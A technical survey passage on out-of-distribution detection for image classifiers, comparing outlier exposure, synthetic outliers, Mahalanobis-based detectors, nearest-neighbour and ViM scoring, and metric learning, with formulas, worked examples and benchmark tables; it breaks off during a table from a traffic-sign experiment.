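Outlier exposure leaves little room for improvement on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without the 300,000 outlier images and tested them on six OOD datasets. Training with the outliers raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.934 to 0.986. The maximum logit and the energy score also averaged 0.986 after outlier exposure, so the choice of score made almost no difference.

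The results were less consistent when the unseen classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. With CIFAR-10 split into known and unseen classes, AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.963. With Tiny ImageNet split the same way, it fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.787.

Wang and colleagues then used larger images and a ResNet-50, with the maximum logit as the score. They tried two outlier sets: Places, which contains scenes, and YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million web photographs. The following table shows the AUROC on the "hard" unseen classes, those most similar to the known ones.

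| Known classes | No outliers | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Bird species | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Car models | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft models | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

Outlier exposure made the detector worse in seven of the eight comparisons. The larger, more varied outlier set did worse than Places in every row, so size and variety alone do not make a good outlier set.

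Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to overlap between training and test outliers in feature space. For each test image, they searched the known-class images and training outliers together for its nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of OOD images were training outliers on the small benchmarks, but often were not on the large ones. They also found that detection got worse as the average distance from each OOD test image to its closest training outliers grew.

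The small and large benchmarks also differ in image size, architecture, number of classes and other ways, so a correlation across them is weak evidence by itself. In a more direct test, YFCC15M replaced the 300,000 images in the CIFAR-10 setting. The average AUROC on the six OOD datasets was still 0.975, but AUROC rose from 0.973 to 0.996 on Places365 and fell from 0.985 to 0.944 on a resized version of LSUN, which is about the score with no outliers.

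The swap mattered most in an open-set test with four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unseen. With the same loss function, the original outliers raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.902 without outliers to 0.987, while YFCC15M lowered it to 0.882. A designer cannot use the measured distance to choose outliers in advance, because computing it requires the unseen test images.

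*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks. All the classifiers are ResNet-18s, and the two outlier methods use the benchmark's own training outliers. The table gives AUROC.

| Known classes | Test set | Softmax score, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
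| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.898 |

On CIFAR, the two methods' results are much closer to each other than to the baseline, which suggests that the choice of outliers matters more than the label they get. On ImageNet-200, both methods barely improve on the baseline, and on its far-OOD sets they do slightly worse.

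Overlap would also explain why the CIFAR-100 classifier gained more on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, even though near-OOD images are usually harder. Its training outliers come from ImageNet classes, as do the images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. None of the far-OOD sets has that connection. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when the outliers come from a different dataset than the known classes, a network can learn how the two datasets differ in appearance instead of learning which classes are unfamiliar.

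### The cost in accuracy

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse on the known classes. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using outliers from the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD supplies and α = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unseen-class test sets, but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outliers.

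They then tested both networks on known classes under covariate shift. The test images included CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and pictures of the same classes from two other collections, CINIC-10 and STL-10. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10%. Accuracy depends only on which label the network ranks first, so lower confidence alone would not have reduced it. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training loss, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images.

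On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell much less in the other experiments, from 95.5% to 94.2% in those of Wang and colleagues and from 95.1% to 94.6% in those of Wan and colleagues. A test on clean images can therefore miss most of the damage. Outlier exposure may do more harm than good in a system that will receive images from new cameras or in bad weather more often than images of new classes.

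### Synthetic outliers

Some applications lack suitable outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so a varied set of faulty recordings is hard to obtain. Real outlier datasets can also contain unnoticed images of the known classes. Wahd (2024) points out in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that a network trained to treat such images as outliers may rely on minor statistical differences between the datasets.

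Generated outliers avoid both problems, but they need to lie at the right distance from the known classes. If they are too close, they reduce accuracy on known images. If they are too far away, the classifier can learn a loose boundary that still accepts many unseen classes. Wahd describes several ways of making them:

- A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a discriminator that tries to tell its images from real ones. For outliers, the generator also gets a signal from the classifier, which pushes it towards images that resemble the training data but that the classifier is unsure about.
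- A variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, can produce images just outside the known classes or near their edges. These then serve as examples for an extra class.
- Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) makes feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples from the regions where the density is low.
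- Wahd's own method uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image of a requested class. The model learns from single labels, such as (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 1) for automobile, and then receives (1, 1). The result is an object with features of both.

Wahd reports that adding these mixed images improved detection for both softmax and metric-learning classifiers. But each method starts from the known classes, which limits the outliers it can produce. A mixture of a cat and a dog lies between those two classes and contains little information about airplanes. VOS samples from the low-density edge of each class, so if the network maps foxes into the middle of the dog features, training on those samples will not make the classifier reject foxes.

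MixOE starts from real outliers and blends them with known images. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula as

x̃ = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the known image. The blends should fill the gap between known classes and outliers. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, however, MixOE's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.887, barely above the 0.880 of the softmax baseline and far below the 0.948 of plain outlier exposure.

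### Recent changes to the outliers and their labels

*BootOOD* (2025) needs no outlier images because it constructs pseudo-outliers from the features of known images. It argues that even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near-OOD inputs. Other methods reduce the difference in appearance between known images and outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes two of them, UDG and ETOOD, which start from unlabelled images that may show known or unseen classes and use clustering to pick out the known ones.

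DAL is meant to prepare the classifier for test outliers unlike those it trained on. It searches the distributions within a limited distance of the training outliers' distribution for the one the classifier handles worst, and trains the classifier on that. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, DAL raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 0.845 to 0.852, but lowered far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.960 to 0.919.

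*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method that learns one low-dimensional subspace for the features of known images and another for those of outliers, while training the network to keep the two apart. The method scores an input by how well each subspace can reconstruct its features. The training outliers still stand in for all unseen classes, so an input that resembles neither group may not get a reliable score.

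Wan and colleagues instead question the uniform label. For a classifier that knows cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus is an outlier, but it looks much more like a truck than a cat. Uniform labels train the network to ignore that resemblance. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with the network's prediction at a higher temperature, softmax(z/T). If the bus has logits of 4 for truck and 0 for each animal, the network gives truck a probability of 0.96. At T = 4, the target is 0.58 for truck and 0.21 for each animal, which is much less confident but still ranks truck first. Training also adjusts T, between 1 and 10, to bring the targets closer to uniform.

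On CIFAR-100, AOE lowered far-OOD FPR95 to 46.1%, from 54.8% with outlier exposure, but near-OOD FPR95 fell only from 30.7% to 30.1%. On ImageNet-200, AOE reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.845 for outlier exposure and 0.833 for the softmax baseline. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.892, above the 0.882 of outlier exposure but below the 0.901 of the classifier trained without outliers.

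## Rejection by distance in feature space

Distance-based detectors reject an image whose features lie too far from those of the training images. The ones described here need no example outliers or retraining, and they use information that the logits lack. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into 10 logits, so many different feature vectors lead to the same logits. An image of an airplane can therefore produce the same logits as an image of a cat even though their features differ.

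### The Mahalanobis detector

Most of these detectors build on the one that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from the features of each training image, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the differences, pooled over all classes. Σ records how much features vary within a class, and in which directions.
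3. For a new image with features h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class, d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).
4. Take the nearest class and use S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) as the score. Accept the image if S(x) ≥ τ.

Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so its features have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5) in Euclidean distance. But (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and (0, 1.5) is 3, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.5² = 2.25 and 3² = 9. If the class were Gaussian, 95% of its members would have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that cutoff would accept (3, 0) and reject (0, 1.5).

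Lee and colleagues justify the method by a link between Gaussian classes and softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the log probability of class c given the features h is

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log P(c),

plus terms that are the same for every class. This is a linear function of h, just as a logit is. One of the shared terms is −½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, which softmax cancels. That term becomes very negative when an input lies far from everything, so a softmax probability can stay high where the Mahalanobis score falls.

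Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also separate classes of other shapes, so its use doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues write only that they "might" be. As evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax. But that accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, while a detector also depends on how far away that mean is.

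The original detector also altered each pixel slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and summed scores from several layers, with weights learned on validation images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, FPR95 was 67.5% for the softmax score and 13.5% for ODIN. The Mahalanobis score on the final features had an FPR95 of 45.5%, and the two additions lowered it to 3.6%. Much of the published advantage over ODIN therefore came from the additions.

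Combining layers has not worked well in later testing. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on the OpenOOD benchmarks. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the multi-layer version has an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.897 for the single-layer version. The detectors described below use only the final features.

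### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Along suitably chosen axes, the squared distance to a class is a sum with one term per direction,

d_c(x) = Σ_j l_j² / λ_j,

where l_j is the image's deviation from the class mean along direction j and λ_j is the variance within a class along it. Dividing by the variance gives every direction about the same weight. If only a few directions separate known from unseen classes, the others add noise that can hide the difference.

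Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images were noticeably farther from the class means than known images were along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but the distances were similar along the rest. Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the directions, had an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.801 for the softmax score.

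Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

S(x) = −min_c [d_c(x) − d_0(x)],

where d_0 is the squared distance to this background distribution. Along a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the class and background Gaussians are almost the same, so the two terms nearly cancel.

Suppose the first of two features separates cats from dogs and the second does not. Cats have their mean at (4, 0) and dogs at (−4, 0), with a variance of 1 along each axis within both classes. The background then has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 17 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Compare a cat at (4, 3), which is unusual only in the second feature, with a fox at (2, 0):

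| | Distance to cats, d_c | Distance to background, d_0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at (4, 3) | 9 | 9.94 | −0.94 |
| Fox at (2, 0) | 4 | 0.24 | 3.76 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance places the fox closer to the known classes than the cat. The relative distance reverses the order.

On real data, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unseen ones, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, only slightly above the softmax score. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.897. The gain was larger on a benchmark of genomic sequences, from 0.531 to 0.690. On that benchmark, the AUROC of the plain distance peaked at 0.662 early in training and then fell, even though the classifier's accuracy kept rising.

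Ren and colleagues found that the relative distance helped much less in some large pretrained networks after fine-tuning on the known classes. For a fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT), the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.944 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the relative distance had 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to tell classes apart, leaving less for the background term to cancel.

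Subtracting the background can also remove useful evidence. In the example above, an input at (4, 30) has a plain squared distance of 900, but its relative distance is −0.94, the same as for the cat at (4, 3). An image that is abnormal only in features the classes share can therefore look as familiar as a normal one. This matters more for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones.

Other repairs change the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting it improves detection of near-OOD images with both the plain and the relative distance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) removes the directions with the least variance. Along a direction with a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of only 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance, even though it may be little more than noise. *Igeood* (2022) notes that implementations commonly use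 a pseudo-inverse when a direction has no variance, because Σ then has no inverse.

ReMaD keeps enough directions to account for 95% or 99% of the variance within classes, depending on how quickly the variances fall off. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested it on three CLIP image encoders that they did not fine-tune. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes and OpenAI's original CLIP, the AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.825 on far-OOD images, but only from 0.640 to 0.658 on near-OOD images. Ordinary Euclidean distance scored 0.500 on the far-OOD images, no better than chance.

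### Nearest neighbours

A single mean can describe a class badly. Suppose half the cats lie near −5 along some axis and the other half near 5. The mean is 0, where there are no cats, but the Mahalanobis detector gives an input at 0 the best possible score.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid this by comparing the new image with individual training images. They divide every feature vector by its length, find the k-th closest training image, and use

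S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖,

where ĥ is the new image's normalised feature vector and ĥ_(k) is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image could make the detector accept everything near it. With k = 50, the neighbourhood must contain 50 training images. A very large k has its own problem, because a class with fewer than k training images has to find some of its neighbours in other classes.

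Sun and colleagues also tested whether the features of each class were Gaussian, and rejected this at the 5% level using a standard statistical test. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, so the comparison of detectors is better evidence. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.946 and an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 0.865 and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

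The results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five, including SVHN, where it accepted 9% of the unseen images and the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 28%. But on Places365 it accepted 84%, compared with 48% for the nearest-neighbour detector. The nearest-neighbour detector did better on average mainly because it avoided the worst failures.

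The main drawback of nearest-neighbour rejection is that it must keep the training features. Sun and colleagues compute them once and store them, and argue that modern approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that a designer still has to maintain an index that grows with the dataset and update it whenever the set of known images changes.

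### ViM: the part of a feature that logits miss

When a network has more features than classes, some changes to the features have no effect on any logit. *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), combines the logits with a separate measure of how unusual the features are.

ViM assumes that the features of known images lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the feature space. To find this subspace, it first moves the origin so that the final layer needs no constant term. It then takes the directions along which the training features are largest. These directions span the principal subspace. Any feature vector splits into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it, the residual r(x). For example, if the subspace is the horizontal plane, the vector (3, 4, 2) has a residual of length 2.

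*In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet test sets, gives the usual number of dimensions for the subspace: 1,000 if there are at least 2,048 features, 512 if there are between 768 and 2,048, and half the number of features otherwise.

ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra, unseen class. The constant is the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, so that the extra logit is on the same scale as the others. The softmax probability of the extra class then measures how likely the image is to be OOD. With the sign changed so that higher means "known", this ranks images in the same order as

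S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α‖r(x)‖,

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual.

Suppose the average top logit is 10 and the average residual has length 2, so α = 10/2 = 5. A cat and an airplane both have logits of (10, 5, 5), so no detector that uses only the logits could separate them. Both have an energy score of 10.01, but the cat's residual has length 2 and the airplane's has length 4. ViM gives the cat a score of 10.01 − 5 × 2 = 0.01 and the airplane 10.01 − 5 × 4 = −9.99.

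The residual alone ignores which class an image resembles, so *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) calls it "class-agnostic". Wang, Li and colleagues found that the residual worked well on Textures but less well on iNaturalist, whose plants and animals require finer distinctions. On BiT, an ImageNet classifier, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier detector they tried.

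ViM uses directions with little variation, which are roughly the ones ReMaD removes, but this is less contradictory than it seems. ViM doesn't divide by the variance, so a single nearly unused direction can't dominate the score. The networks also differ. Wang, Li and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet, whereas Bolluyt and Comaniciu used general-purpose encoders that had not been trained to separate the target classes.

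### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

How well a distance-based detector works depends heavily on the network. The following table gives the AUROCs that Yahiaoui and colleagues report for two ImageNet-1K classifiers.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near-OOD | ResNet-50, far-OOD | ViT-B/16, near-OOD | ViT-B/16, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.926 |
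| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.741 | 0.908 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.770 | 0.928 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance came last at both near-OOD and far-OOD detection on the ResNet-50, and was barely better than chance on near-OOD images. On the vision transformer, it came second on near-OOD images and nearly matched the best detector on far-OOD ones.

Accuracy doesn't explain such differences. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on NINCO using the Mahalanobis detector. A SwinV2 with an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1% had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a ViT with an accuracy of 84.5% had an FPR95 of 31.3%. They traced the difference to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors.

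If the feature vectors of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, their lengths should be almost equal. The expected squared length is ‖μ_c‖² plus the sum of the variances, where μ_c is the class mean, and the actual squared length is nearly always close to this value. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector has a length between 30 and 34. In the SwinV2, the lengths varied far more than expected under the fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them. In the ViT, they were roughly as expected.

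Unequal lengths undermine the shared covariance. Classes with long features also tend to have widely spread features, so a single matrix is too narrow for them and too wide for classes with short features. Suppose cats have their mean at (10, 0) with a variance of 4 in every direction, and dogs have theirs at (0, 2) with a variance of 0.16. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is 2.08. Consider two images:

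- An airplane at (−1, 1) has a squared distance of 2/2.08 = 0.96 to the dogs. With the dogs' own variance, it would be 12.5.
- A cat at (10, 3) has a squared distance of 9/2.08 = 4.33 to the cats. With the cats' own variance, it would be 2.25.

The detector therefore ranks the airplane as more familiar than the cat. The airplane's feature vector is short, which places it near a class whose true spread is much smaller than the shared matrix implies.

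The SwinV2 showed this effect on real images. Images with longer features got larger distances, whether or not they belonged to a known class. When Müller and Hein shortened the features of OOD images, the detector missed more of them, and when they lengthened the features, it missed fewer.

Short feature vectors tend to lower the energy score, so an image can be classed as unfamiliar by its energy score but as familiar by the Mahalanobis detector. Müller and Hein also found that in some networks unseen images do not have shorter feature vectors, so neither kind of detector can rely on length across all networks.

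Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length,

ĥ = h / ‖h‖,

and then applies the Mahalanobis detector as before. It normalises the training features first and computes the means and the covariance from the normalised vectors. Only the direction of a feature vector now matters. In the example above, the airplane's direction is 45° away from that of the average dog, while the cat's is only 17° away from that of the average cat, so the cat now looks more familiar.

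Normalising also made the spread of the classes more alike. Müller and Hein measured how much each class's covariance differed from the shared covariance, with 0 meaning no difference. The figure fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 for a DeiT3, another transformer. It stayed at 0.05 for the ViT, whose feature lengths were already regular.

After normalisation, the wrongly rejected known images were also spread more evenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the SwinV2's rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. Random rejections would come from roughly 900. Some classes therefore still have more than their share of rejections, which an overall FPR95 doesn't show.

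Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet classifiers and the five OOD datasets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five datasets for some of the classifiers, and the average over all 44. "21K" marks networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

| Classifier | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B (21K) | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
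| DeiT3-B (21K) | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (21K) | 25.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| EVA02-L (21K) | 19.7% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training (21K) | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising helped the plain detector on 41 of the 44 classifiers and the relative one on 39. On 30 of them, Mahalanobis++ was the best detector tested. ViM averaged 41.9% and the nearest-neighbour detector 48.9%. The nearest-neighbour detector also uses normalised features, so the result depends on the covariance as well as normalisation.

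Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation. The lengths of their features already fitted the Gaussian assumption, so normalising the features removed information without correcting anything. The third exception is one of the two ResNet-50s in the table. The other ResNet-50 improved more than any other model in the table, so the way a network learned its features evidently matters at least as much as its architecture.

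Many of the 44 classifiers are different sizes of the same model, so they are not 44 independent tests. Those trained on ImageNet-21K may also have seen some of the supposedly unseen classes, because SSB-hard draws on the same collection. This could inflate their absolute scores, but it is less of a problem for the comparison before and after normalisation, which uses the same network and images.

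An image of a single colour activates few of a network's features, so its feature vector is short, and the plain Mahalanobis detector may accept it. *In or Out?* includes 17 types of very simple artificial images as "unit tests", and Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the images. Plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP-based ViT. Mahalanobis++ passed every test on all three.

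The change also helped on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 over eight classifiers fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. But for the ResNet-18 it fell only from 79.5% to 72.9%, which would still be far too high for most uses.

### MahaVar: the spread of distances across classes

All the Mahalanobis detectors so far use only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the distances to the others. They sorted the distances from each image to all the class means and found that a known image usually has one small distance, followed by a sharp rise to a plateau. For unseen images the rise was less pronounced. Their score adds the variance of the distances to Mahalanobis++:

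S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)].

Suppose a known image has distances of 2, 20, 20 and 20 from four classes, and an unseen one has distances of 2, 8, 8 and 8. Mahalanobis++ gives both a score of −2. The variances of the distances are 60.75 for the known image and 6.75 for the unseen one. Adding α times the variance, with α = 0.1, raises the known image's score to 4.1 and the unseen one's to −1.3.

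Kim and Yoon explain the pattern through neural collapse, in which long training tends to pack each class tightly around its mean and space the means evenly. If an image from a known class lay exactly on its class mean and every other mean were at the same squared distance g, the variance of the squared distances across K classes would be (K − 1)g²/K². They prove that the variance stays close to this value when the image is slightly off its class mean.

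It is harder to show that unseen images have a lower variance. One of Kim and Yoon's theorems guarantees this if the image's features are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, the absolute value of the cosine must be below about 0.03, and the features of an unseen fox are unlikely to be that close to perpendicular to the mean of every known animal class. A second result drops this condition but assumes that the features of known classes lie in the subspace spanned by the class means, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealised limit.

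Under the same idealisation, with unit-length features and Euclidean distance, the variance is proportional to the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in that subspace. The new term is therefore related to ViM's residual, since both respond to features that known classes do not use. A fox whose features mix those of cats and dogs therefore gets as high a variance as a real cat.

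Across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, the added term raised the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. The gains by dataset were modest but fairly consistent:

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.645 | 0.715 | 0.730 |
| NINCO | 0.780 | 0.856 | 0.869 |
| iNaturalist | 0.849 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Textures | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
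| OpenImage-O | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.933 |

Normalising the features helped much more than adding the variance to normalised features. But when Kim and Yoon added the variance to the plain detector, the average AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.868, nearly as much as with normalisation. The two changes therefore seem to correct many of the same mistakes. The variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 0.599.

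On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MahaVar raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.838. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar raised it from 0.908 to 0.911, but the nearest-neighbour detector still scored higher, at 0.918.

The gain on ImageNet was about 0.012 for the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but only 0.003 for the ViT-B. Evenly spaced means for 1,000 classes need at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT-B has only 768 features, compared with 2,048 and 1,024 for the other two. Kim and Yoon suggest using the variance when a network has at least about as many features as classes. The evidence for this rule is weak because the three networks also differ in many other ways.

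MahaVar also needs a value for α, which plain Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++ do not. Kim and Yoon chose values between 0.05 and 0.1 for the three networks, using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the test sets. This overlap can't fully explain the improvement, which was larger on SSB-hard, NINCO and iNaturalist than on OpenImage-O. The choice of α still matters, since raising it to 0.2 lowered the ResNet-50's validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. A ratio-based variant without α did about as well on that network, with an AUROC of 0.884 on the test sets, against 0.882 for the tuned version.

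### Assumptions, memory and cost

All these detectors run the training images through the network once before use, but they differ in what they must store afterwards. The memory figures below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and four bytes per number.

| Detector | What it assumes about known images | What it stores | Memory | Extra work per image |
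|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Each class is Gaussian, with a shared covariance | Class means and one inverse covariance | 25 MB | One distance per class |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, and a single Gaussian describes the background | A second mean and inverse covariance as well | 42 MB | One more distance |
| Mahalanobis++ | The directions of features fit the Gaussian model better than the raw features | The same as Mahalanobis | 25 MB | Normalising the features |
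| MahaVar | They are close to one class and far from the others | The same, plus α | 25 MB | The variance of the distances |
| Nearest neighbours | They have many training images nearby | All the training features | 10 GB | A search through the training set |
| ViM | Their features lie near a flat subspace | The directions outside the subspace, plus α | 9 MB | One projection and the energy score |

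The storage figures for the Mahalanobis detectors fit Bolluyt and Comaniciu's measurements of 2 to 6 MB per dataset for encoders with 512 to 768 features. One encoder can therefore serve several classification tasks, with a small file of means and covariances for each.

An exact search with the nearest-neighbour detector requires about 2.5 billion multiplications per image in this setting, roughly 400 times as many as the Mahalanobis detector. An approximate index reduces the search time, but the detector still needs the training features or a compressed version of them. ViM's projection takes about as much computation as the classifier's final layer.

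## Training the feature space by metric learning

The distance-based detectors in the previous section use whatever features the classifier learned. Cross-entropy training shapes those features only indirectly, by requiring the correct logit to exceed the others. A cat image whose features lie far from those of all other cat images can meet that requirement as well as a typical one. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues point out that softmax maps many different logit vectors to the same probabilities, so a low loss does not guarantee tight clusters.

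Metric learning uses a loss that depends on the distances between examples in feature space. If training pulls images of cats together and pushes them away from images of dogs, it leaves more empty space between the two classes. An unseen animal is easier to reject if its features fall in that space, but the loss does not ensure that they do.

### Pairs and triplets

The contrastive loss compares two images at a time. If D is the distance between their feature vectors and m is a chosen margin, the loss is

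½ D² for two images of the same class, and
½ max(0, m − D)² for two images of different classes.

With m = 1, two cats that are 0.4 apart contribute 0.08. A cat and a dog that are 0.4 apart contribute 0.18, and they contribute nothing once they are at least 1 apart.

The triplet loss compares an image a, called the anchor, with an image p of the same class and an image n of another class:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

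where d is usually the squared Euclidean distance. Suppose a cat is at a distance of 0.5 from another cat and 1.2 from a dog, and the margin is 1. The loss is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3. Training can lower it by moving the cats closer together or the dog farther away, and it reaches zero when the dog is at least 1 farther away than the other cat.

The triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so distances of 20 and 21 also give a loss of zero. A class can therefore stay widely spread. Many triplets satisfy the margin early in training and then contribute nothing to it, so results depend on which triplets the designer picks. Designers commonly pick "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. The dog above is semi-hard because its distance of 1.2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

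### An early test on traffic signs

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues applied the contrastive loss to OOD detection in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018), when most researchers were working with softmax scores. They distinguished novelties (unseen classes related to the known ones) from anomalies (unseen classes unrelated to them), which is roughly the division between near-OOD and far-OOD. Their most realistic experiment used photographs of traffic signs, with some classes of sign as known and others as unseen. The table gives FPR95.

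| Unseen inputs | How they split the signs | ODIN | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other signs | Similar signs kept together | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Other signs | At random, average of 10 splits | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Background patches | Similar signs kept together | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Background patches | At random, average of 10 splits | 8.4% | 1.9% |

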